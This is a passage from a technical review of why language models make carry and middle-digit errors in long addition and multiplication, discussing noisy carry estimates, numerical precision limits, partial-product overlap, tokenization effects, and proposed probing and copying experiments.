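The two wrong answers, both with potentials near 2, changed after smaller shifts than the two correct ones, as the noisy estimate predicts. But there are only four examples, and the intervention is at the last layer. There, a direction from 4 to 5 raises the score of 5 relative to 4 almost by construction, so it will first flip the cases where the two scores are already close. The result links small score differences to potentials near a whole number, but it does not show that earlier layers calculate a continuous potential and then round it.

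Other attempts to control a carry inside a model have mostly failed. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied additions with up to six digits in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at successive stages of its training. Probes could decode the carries, but shifting the hidden state along the probes' directions did not change the answers as intended.

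Dalton then tried replacing hidden states in two ways, using 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries in one column. Replacing a learned part of the hidden state produced the expected answer in 1.6% of cases for an early version of the model and 12.5% for the final one. Replacing the hidden states at the eight tokens before the column's calculation never produced the expected answer.

The two studies used different standards. Dalton required the whole answer to be right after the change, in a model that writes out its calculation, while Wen and colleagues looked at a single digit just before the model wrote it. Dalton notes that the carry might be spread over many places, or that the interventions might have targeted the wrong ones. Still, researchers evidently cannot always change a carry that they can read.

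### How far to the right the estimate reaches

σ indicates how much of the number to the right the estimate can take into account. One unit in the next column changes Φ by 0.1, or two standard deviations when σ = 0.05. One unit in the second column changes it by 0.01, a fifth of a standard deviation. The whole third column contributes at most 0.027, about half a standard deviation. The noise therefore hides nearly everything beyond the second column, and all but large differences within it.

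This limits absolute resolution, but the limit depends on which digit the model is writing. In the example, a noise level of 0.05 at the millions digit corresponds to 50,000, or about one part in 26 million of the sum. At the thousands digit, the same noise corresponds to only 50. The model makes a new estimate for each digit, and each estimate needs only one or two significant figures, so no hidden state has to represent the entire sum to one part in 26 million.

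The imprecision is therefore in the carry, an intermediate quantity. The model can represent every input digit exactly at its own token and still derive only an approximate carry from those digits.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose a simpler explanation for carry errors, that models consider only the next column to the right and guess when that column doesn't determine the carry. When adding two numbers, this happens only if the column's digits sum to 9, because the carry then depends on columns the model ignores.

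For sums of two three-digit numbers, the rule predicts that the first digit will be right 97.4% of the time. Without a solved example, Gemma 7B got 97.1% right and Mistral-7B 94.6%. Both made errors mainly when the middle digits added up to 9. While the models were writing the first digit, probes read the answer's last digit with less than 24% accuracy, which suggests the models made little use of the units column.

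When three numbers are added, the carry from further right is at most 2, so the next column leaves the carry uncertain only if its digits sum to 8, 9, 18 or 19. In the false carry above, they summed to 7. The rule therefore predicts no error at this digit, whereas the noisy estimate predicts a 2% chance of one. A single mistake is not enough to decide between the accounts, especially since Baeumel and colleagues present their rule as an upper limit on accuracy.

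The accounts differ more clearly when the next column alone doesn't determine the carry, which happens when it adds up to 9. Under the simple rule, the model then guesses and is wrong half the time, whatever the later columns contain. Under the noisy estimate with σ = 0.05, the chance of error is only about 2% if all later columns are 0, because Φ is 0.9, but it is 50% if the second column adds up to 10 and the rest are 0, because Φ is exactly 1. Sorting errors by the sum of the second column would therefore test the accounts directly.

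### More numbers and longer numbers

The fitted noise increases sharply with the number of inputs. Wen and colleagues found σ ≈ 0.05 for three numbers, 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. The formula gives average error rates per digit of 4%, about 10% and 20% respectively. At σ = 0.25, even a carry potential halfway between two whole numbers, where errors are least likely, leads to an error almost 5% of the time.

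The measured σ grew fivefold between three inputs and five, which is more than the sum of separate small errors from each input can explain. If those errors were equally large, σ would grow by a factor of about 1.3 if they were independent and about 1.7 if they all pointed in the same direction. The model must therefore also be handling each number less accurately when there are more of them.

Wen and colleagues also state that longer numbers increase the noise, but they do not report σ for the same model at different lengths. Their closest comparison is between Qwen3-4B on 10 digits and Qwen3-8B on 12, which both have σ ≈ 0.05. They expect the smaller model to be noisier on the longer numbers, but they did not test this.

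Falling accuracy on longer sums is not evidence of rising noise either, because longer sums have more close carries. Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors look largely independent, as if the model had the same chance p of failing at each close carry. A sum with n close carries would then be correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When two random numbers are added, about 19% of the columns have a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1, or about two columns in a 10-digit sum and 19 in a 100-digit sum. If p is 1% at both lengths, accuracy falls from 98% to 83% with no increase in noise.

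The source of the noise is also untested. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention becomes diluted over long inputs, and that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, limits precision. They found that the column sum and the carry suddenly become readable at layer 24, and that the carry's readability rises most sharply in the output of the attention blocks. The error could therefore plausibly arise in attention, but these results don't show whether attention gives too little weight to the right digits, mixes in wrong ones, or delivers accurate digits that later steps combine poorly.

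### What few bits per component can rule out

Rounding inside the computer is another possible source of error. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved limits on what transformers can calculate when each component has only a few bits. Their theorems compare how wide the hidden states of networks with a fixed number of layers must be as problems grow.

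If the number of bits stays fixed as the input gets longer, a network can still add two n-digit numbers with a width of order n². But no polynomial width is enough to add many numbers, or to multiply two, at every problem size. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input length, a network of constant width can add any quantity of numbers, and a width of order n² is enough for multiplication.

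The proof for addition uses the majority problem, which asks whether at least half of a list of bits are 1. Simple circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot solve it, and transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision are no more powerful. But a long addition can encode the problem. For a list of ten bits, the addition contains a 99 for each 1, a 0 for each 0, and further two-digit numbers that total 505. If five bits are 1, the sum is 1,000, and if four are 1, it is 901. The first digit is therefore 1 exactly when at least half the bits are 1. A network that always wrote this digit correctly, however long the list, would solve the majority problem.

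The argument holds even if every number has only two digits, so the difficulty comes from how many numbers are added, not from their length. The theorem therefore does not explain Qwen3-4B's errors when adding three 10-digit numbers. A network that can add two numbers can add three by repeating the operation in further layers.

The theorem also does not specify the length or number of inputs at which a particular model must fail, and it does not cover models that write out intermediate steps. The positive results show that a working network exists, but not that training will find one.

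Feng and colleagues trained small networks with three or five layers, using either 32-bit precision or bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Both versions added two numbers of up to 32 digits with over 94% accuracy. When adding three binary numbers, the 32-bit networks stayed nearly perfect, but accuracy in bfloat16 fell markedly as the numbers grew from 7 to 10 digits. The theorem does not imply that adding three numbers is hard, so the coarse rounding may have disrupted training.

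They also compressed the weights of Llama 3.1 8B from 16 to 4 bits, which lowered its accuracy on sums of three numbers by up to nearly 20%. This is not a direct test of the theorem either, because the theorem concerns limited precision in the values the network computes, not in its weights.

Wen and colleagues ran all their models in bfloat16, which rounds a component between 1 and 2 by at most 0.004, less than a tenth of the fitted noise of 0.05. A single rounding step is too small to explain the noise if one component holds the carry potential at its natural scale. The error could be larger if the potential is a small part of much larger components, or if rounding errors build up over the 36 layers. Running Qwen3-4B in 32-bit precision and fitting σ again would show how much rounding contributes.

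## Why the middle digits of results go wrong

In long sums, a model can get a digit wrong in any column whose incoming carry is close to a threshold. Errors in products cluster in the middle, and models often get the first and last digits of a long product right but do no better than guessing on the digits between them.

Lost precision and the difficulty of the calculation could each explain errors in the middle digits. A rough size gives a number's first digits and an exact residue gives its last ones, so a model that keeps only these lacks the middle digits. The middle columns of a product also take the most work to calculate, so a model that represents both factors perfectly could still get those digits wrong.

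### Accuracy by digit position

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) give the clearest measurement of accuracy by digit position in pretrained models. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on products of numbers with three to five digits, putting spaces between the digits so that each was its own token. The models got the first and last digits of the answers right more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, the same as guessing. The drop was largest for the longest factors and persisted with ten times as many training examples.

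Accuracy recovers at the end of the answer, which rules out a simple build-up of errors. If each wrong digit made the next one more likely to be wrong, the last digit would be the least accurate.

Models of that time without extra training on multiplication were much worse at predicting the last digit. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) gave three models two solved examples and then a new multiplication problem. They ran each model many times with random parts of the network switched off and measured the probability it gave the correct digit. The table shows averages over ten products of two five-digit numbers.

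| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, when given all earlier digits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

When the Llama models wrote the whole answer themselves, they did no better on the last digit than guessing from how often each digit ends a product, which would score about 0.15. The last digit should be easy, because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors.

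Part of this failure may come from getting the answer's length wrong. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, the Llama models most often wrote five digits instead of six. Gambardella and colleagues did not measure the middle digits, so their results complicate the U-shaped curve but don't contradict it. These models seem to learn to produce a reliable last digit only with practice at multiplication.

Bolton and colleagues' error counts give indirect evidence from a current model, Qwen3.5-2B. When both factors had at most two digits, about 97% of the model's wrong answers had a wrong tens digit. When at least one factor had three or more digits, only about 14% did. When both factors had three digits, about three quarters of the wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit. The errors therefore move left as the product gets longer, which keeps them near the middle.

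Small networks trained from scratch on multiplication also show the pattern, but they are a separate kind of evidence because they were never trained on ordinary text. *Why Can’t Transformers Learn Multiplication?* trained a two-layer network on products of two four-digit numbers, with the answer written from the units digit upwards. The network learned the units, the tens and the leading digit first, and then the hundreds. It never learned the other four digits, and fewer than 1% of its answers were entirely right. A 12-layer network got stuck in the same way.

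This network wrote the units digit first, so it had already produced the lower digits when it reached the middle ones. Its errors therefore cannot come mainly from writing digits from the left while carries move from the right.

### What each code predicts

The table shows how often a model should get each digit of a ten-digit result right, counting from the left, under three ways of representing the result. It assumes that the model writes the digits it can read from its representation, that readings of the result's size scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1%, and that errors on a separate digit circle occur 2% of the time. The figures are calculated from the definitions of the codes, not taken from a published finding.

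| Code for the result | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th to 7th | 8th to 10th |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Size only | 96% | 60% | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| One circle per digit | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Size and exact residue modulo 1,000 | 96% | 60% | 13% | 10% | 100% |

If a model encodes only a number's approximate size, it loses the last digits first. If it encodes each digit on its own circle and all the circles are equally noisy, errors are equally likely at every position. Only a size code combined with a residue (the remainder after division by a fixed number) makes the middle digits the least accurate, as the combining rule for periodic codes implies. In a ten-digit result, the size determines about the first two digits and the residue determines the last three, which leaves about five in the middle undetermined.

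The gap should widen by one digit for every digit added to the result, unless the codes become more precise. In a six-digit result, only about one digit would be undetermined.

The bottom row looks much like the curve Deng and colleagues measured, but it greatly underestimates accuracy on addition. If the model had to guess five middle digits, it would get a ten-digit sum entirely right about once in 100,000 tries. Qwen3-4B got 28.1% of its sums of three 10-digit numbers right without written reasoning. It must therefore calculate the middle digits of sums in some other way, and the probes that read its column totals at each digit suggest that it works column by column.

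So a product's middle digits may be missing from the model's result because the model failed to calculate those columns, not because of the codes. In that case, the model has only a rough size and a few last digits.

### How much each column of a product needs

In long multiplication, every digit of one factor meets every digit of the other, and each of these partial products belongs to one column. For 738 × 215 = 158,670, the columns are:

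| Column | Partial products | Their sum | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Units | 8×5 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Tens | 3×5, 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 7×5, 3×1, 8×2 | 54 | 2 | 56 | 6 |
| Thousands | 7×1, 3×2 | 13 | 5 | 18 | 8 |
| Ten thousands | 7×2 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| Hundred thousands | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When two three-digit numbers are multiplied, the columns contain 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 partial products, from right to left. With two ten-digit numbers, the middle column contains ten. In addition of two numbers, every column contains only two digits and a carry of at most 1.

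The leading digits also depend on everything to their right, but a rough estimate is usually enough. Rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 = 240,000 gives the correct first digit, and Gambardella and colleagues think it likely that the models do something like this. The shortcut can fail, though such cases are rare among random numbers. For example, the square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 begins with 9, while the square of the next whole number begins with 1.

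Deng and colleagues turned this reasoning into a measure by keeping only a few digits of the factors, setting the rest to zero, and counting how often the product still had the right digit in a given position. Two input digits are always enough for the units digit. Small sets of digits also work fairly well for the leading digit but poorly for the middle ones, so the best scores for small sets form the same U-shape as the models' accuracy. The researchers conclude that models first learn shortcuts that need few digits, and use more input digits only when training requires it. The match alone does not prove that the models use these particular shortcuts.

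Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, measured the dependence on the input in another way. They use binary numbers and define the sensitivity of an output digit as the number of input bits that would change it if flipped, averaged over all inputs. When both factors have N bits, the digit in position k of the product has a sensitivity of about

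min(k, 2N − k)

A digit's sensitivity is the average number of input bits that would change it if flipped individually. In the product of two N-bit numbers, it is about 1 for the digits at the ends and N for those in the middle. For two 12-bit factors, flipping any one of the 24 input bits has about an even chance of changing the middle digit. For addition, sensitivity stays low in every position. Sensitivity matters for learning because, according to earlier theoretical work, transformers can represent a highly sensitive function only with finely tuned weights, which training seldom finds.

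They then trained small transformers on products of 12-bit numbers. Accuracy dropped for the middle digits even where the digits at both ends were always right. The drop also appeared when a network predicted all the digits separately, in parallel, so errors in earlier digits cannot have caused it.

The factors in this experiment consist only of ones and zeros, so the networks had almost nothing to represent imprecisely. When the researchers let the networks write out the steps of a fast multiplication method, at least 99.8% of the products were right for factors of 8 to 16 bits. The earlier errors therefore came from having too few steps, not from unclear inputs.

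Amiri and colleagues also prove that the number of written steps needed for the middle digit grows at least in proportion to N. The proof covers the worst case in an idealized transformer whose attention heads each attend to exactly one position, so it does not establish a length at which a real model must fail.

Leading models' addition errors fit the contrast in sensitivity. Bie and colleagues tested sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, to check whether errors at close carries are independent. They found no rise in errors in the middle, though several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry.

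### Moving the errors by changing the multiplier

Digits farther from the ends of the answer normally depend on more partial products. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) separated these two factors by setting some of the multiplier's digits to zero. They trained one-layer networks from scratch to multiply five-digit numbers by multipliers of different forms. The table shows the percentage of correct digits in each position, rounded to whole numbers, with the units as position 1. Dashes mark positions that are always zero.

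| Multiplier, for example | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | – | – | – | – | 98 | 95 | 94 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 37 | – | – | – | 94 | 45 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 100 |
| 30,007 | 99 | 97 | 95 | 85 | 40 | 29 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 52,937 | 91 | 40 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 | 100 |

When only one digit varies, each position is correct at least 94% of the time. Accuracy dips slightly in the middle, where a digit both receives a carry and passes one on.

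With a multiplier such as 30,007, the network multiplies by the 3 and by the 7, and the two partial results overlap only in positions 5 and 6. Accuracy drops sharply in just these two positions. With 37, the partial results overlap in positions 2 to 6, and accuracy is low in all five.

The errors follow the overlap between partial results. In the best comparison, the tens digit is right 99.5% of the time with multipliers like 30,007 but 32.0% of the time with multipliers like 37, even though the larger multipliers give much longer products. If the errors came from a gap between a rough size and a fixed residue, they would not shift with the multiplier in this way.

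These networks were tiny and only briefly trained, and pretrained models may work differently. Qiu and colleagues also largely fixed the problem. With 12 layers and more easy examples in training, the networks got 79.1% of the products of two five-digit numbers right, and 99.9% when they wrote the answers from the units digit up. The networks received the factors as the same digits in every case.

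Bolton and colleagues' counts fit the overlap account less well. The tens column contains two partial products whether the factors have two digits or three, yet Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong much more often when both factors had two digits. Neither the number of partial products nor a residue with a fixed modulus explains this difference. How often such problems appeared in the training data may play a part.

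### Training and format with the same digits

Several experiments removed most of the errors in the middle digits by changing something other than how the network represents the factors. This suggests that imprecise inputs did not cause most of those errors.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, the successful networks had to keep track of a running total for each column, the sum of its partial products plus the incoming carry. For 738 × 215, the running totals are 40, 27, 56, 18, 15 and 1. Each total determines the column's digit and the next carry. Linear probes read these totals much more accurately from a successful network than from one with ordinary training. When the researchers changed one digit of a factor, the ordinary network's scores for the middle digits did not change as they should have.

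The researchers then added a second training goal of making the running total readable by a linear probe at every digit. With this change alone, the network that had been stuck below 1% accuracy learned to multiply perfectly. The input was the same, so the network had been missing the intermediate result. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* attributes the original failure to long-range dependencies, because a middle digit requires information from many distant tokens and ordinary training settles on a solution that never gathers it.

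Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that these dependencies come from how the problem is laid out, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranges the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid, where each step needs only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for these steps from numbers of 2 to 6 bits, then made no errors when tested on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

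The objection is right about multiplication in general, but a language model that answers directly still faces the difficulty. The grid contains every partial product before the network starts, and the network repeats its rule 4,106 times for the longest numbers. A language model has to find the right pairs of digits itself, and it has only a few dozen layers for each token it writes. Wei also tried five other kinds of network on the same grid, including transformers. They all learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it.

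Wei's method rounds the values in the grid to whole numbers after each step, so small errors disappear before they can add up. Researchers have not shown that language models round their intermediate results in this way.

Even the spacing of the digits can affect accuracy. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer networks with 4.8 million parameters on a million products of four-digit numbers. Three networks trained with a space between all digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of the products right. One trained without spaces got 1% right, and its middle digits never improved. Only one network was trained without spaces, but the difference is far larger than the spread among the other three.

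Both formats contain the same digits. Satariyan and colleagues think the spaces help because the hidden state at a space doesn't have to represent a digit of its own, so it can be used to prepare the next one. In the spaced networks, the outer digits became correct first and the two middle digits last.

### Off by one, or off by an even number

The size of an error can help show whether the model calculated a digit imprecisely or hardly calculated it at all. In the spaced networks, the remaining errors were mostly in the fourth and fifth digits from the right, and almost all were off by one.

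Satariyan and colleagues found that the network represents the incoming carry as an angle on a ring, in the hidden state at the space before the digit. For the fourth digit from the right, they replaced this hidden state with one from a product that had the same or nearly the same column sum but a different carry. The digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases when one layer remained after the replacement. Because the column sums were matched, the replacement could have transferred the column's final result instead of the carry.

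Carries in these products go up to 30. If the 31 possible values were evenly spaced around a full ring, they would be 11.6° apart, and an angular error of more than 5.8° would shift the carry by one. On a digit circle, the error would have to exceed 18° to shift the digit by one. A slightly imprecise carry is therefore a plausible cause of these errors, though a small error on the digit circle would look the same.

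This is the best case for lost precision as a cause of errors in the middle digits, and it concerns an intermediate quantity in networks that have nearly mastered the task. In Deng and colleagues' models and Qiu and colleagues' one-layer networks, accuracy on the middle digits was close to chance, much lower than it would be if carries were wrong by only one.

The noisy carry model for addition, in its original form, does not work for multiplication. Bolton and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers and got σ = 0.13 with an R² of −1.74, which means the curve predicts the error rates worse than their average does. Errors were not concentrated where the carry potential was close to a whole number.

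But this rules out only noise that is equally large everywhere. The carry potential stays below 3 when three numbers are added, but reaches 17 in 99 × 99. Noise of 5% of the potential would be 0.85 at the top of this range, and errors would no longer gather near whole numbers. A fit in which σ grows with the potential would test whether the noise scales this way.

In the highest columns, the errors do look like carry errors. The wrong digits were off by one 64% of the time in the ten-thousands column and 85% of the time in the hundred-thousands column, compared with about 20% for random wrong digits. Only the longest products reach these columns, so the counts are small.

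In the lower columns, the model's wrong digits usually had the correct parity, as described earlier for the tens. In products of two three-digit numbers, 91% of wrong hundreds digits had the correct parity, close to the 92.7% for the tens. Llama 3.2 3B did not show this pattern, even when spaces forced it to read one digit at a time. Neither did Gemma 4 E2B, but both models got so few products right that they may have been guessing.

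An answer with the right units digit and the right parity in the tens digit is off by a multiple of 20, so the model has the product's residue modulo 20 but not modulo 100. The residue modulo 20 depends only on the factors' residues modulo 20, which gives 400 combinations to learn, compared with 10,000 for modulo 100. The model may therefore get the parity right because parity is easier to calculate, and not because it computes a precise tens digit that later loses precision. This does not explain the hundreds digits.

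The errors may also come from how the model arranges digits internally. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* reports that its successful network places the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Moving to a neighbouring corner of the same pentagon would change a digit by 4 or 6 and keep its parity. If Qwen3.5-2B used this layout, its wrong tens digits should be off by 4 or 6 more often than by 2 or 8.

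The small average error of 1.1% is weak evidence for a rough size code, because any method that gets every digit except the tens right would produce an average error of about this size. Most products of two-digit numbers have four digits, and the model's mistakes in them are nearly all in the tens. A tens digit that is off by 4 changes a product of 3,000 by 1.3%.

### Errors at token boundaries

When a model writes several digits per token, errors in the middle of a sum can depend on how the digits are grouped into tokens. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) had a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 add numbers of seven to nine digits. This model groups digits in threes from the left. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, made the groups start from the right and raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators worked about as well.

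Without commas, most errors occurred when the sum was longer than both inputs. The model got only 8.25% of these sums right, and nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the first groups add up to 830 + 352 = 1182, which is one digit too long for the first token of the answer. The last digit of that total, plus a carry, becomes the fourth digit of the answer and has to go into the next token.

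The model could add the same numbers when commas aligned the digit groups, so it evidently had the digits. The errors arise when it matches input groups to output groups.

A few errors remained when the groups lined up or the answer was no longer than the inputs. Of these 81 errors, 77 were off by one, nearly all of them in the last digit of an output token. That digit receives the carry from the next group, which the model has not yet written. Carries within a group are part of a single token's calculation and seem to cause few problems. This would also explain why Singh and Strouse found no link between accuracy and the total number of carries.

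In a nine-digit sum with groups aligned from the right, errors tend to fall on the third and sixth digits. The digits next to them are nearly always right, but averaging over sums of different lengths could make the errors look like a general weakness in the middle.

### Is lost precision the cause?

The claim that lost precision causes errors in the middle digits depends on several premises, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

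There is little support for the explanation that models read the middle digits of their inputs less precisely than the others. When every digit has its own token, the middle digits are as distinct as the rest. The last token of a long number does lose exact information about earlier groups of digits, but the model can use attention to retrieve those digits from their own positions.

A copying task would test whether pretrained models lose the middle digits of a number when they read it. The model would see a random 20-digit number and copy it without any calculation. If it had lost the middle digits, the copy should contain errors there. A correct copy would show that attention can retrieve every digit from its own token, but not that any single vector contains the whole number.

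Another premise is that the model holds its result as a rough size plus a residue. There is good evidence for this in several models for sums of two-digit numbers. For long results, the main evidence is the shape of the accuracy curve, which the number of partial products also explains. When Qiu and colleagues varied the overlap in the one-layer networks, the errors followed it.

A similar test could give a pretrained model multiplications that vary in length but never require a carry. In 3,120,213,302 × 3 = 9,360,639,906, each column has one partial product and no carry, and the same is true when any longer number made of the digits 0 to 3 is multiplied by 3. If the model has to represent the result as a rough size and a fixed residue, it should get the middle digits wrong as the numbers grow. If overlapping partial products and carries cause the errors, every digit should stay accurate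 at any length where the model can still align the digits. The copying test would serve as a control, since a model that loses its place in a long number would fail both tests.

The last premise, that the intermediate results in the middle columns are too imprecise, is the most plausible of the three. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the running total can reach 350 in the middle but only 81 in the units column. Any code that represents this total by size must therefore be more than four times as precise in the middle, relative to its range, to give the right digit. The near misses in the spaced networks fit this premise well.

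Probes for the running total could show whether the same is true of pretrained models. If a probe reads 55 or 57 from the hidden state where the total should be 56, the model has done the calculation but lost some precision. If the probe finds no trace of the total, the model has probably not collected the partial products. Patching in the missing total should then correct both the digit and the next carry. In the networks that failed in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, the totals were hard to read and the middle digits barely responded to the inputs they should depend on, which suggests that the networks never did the calculation.
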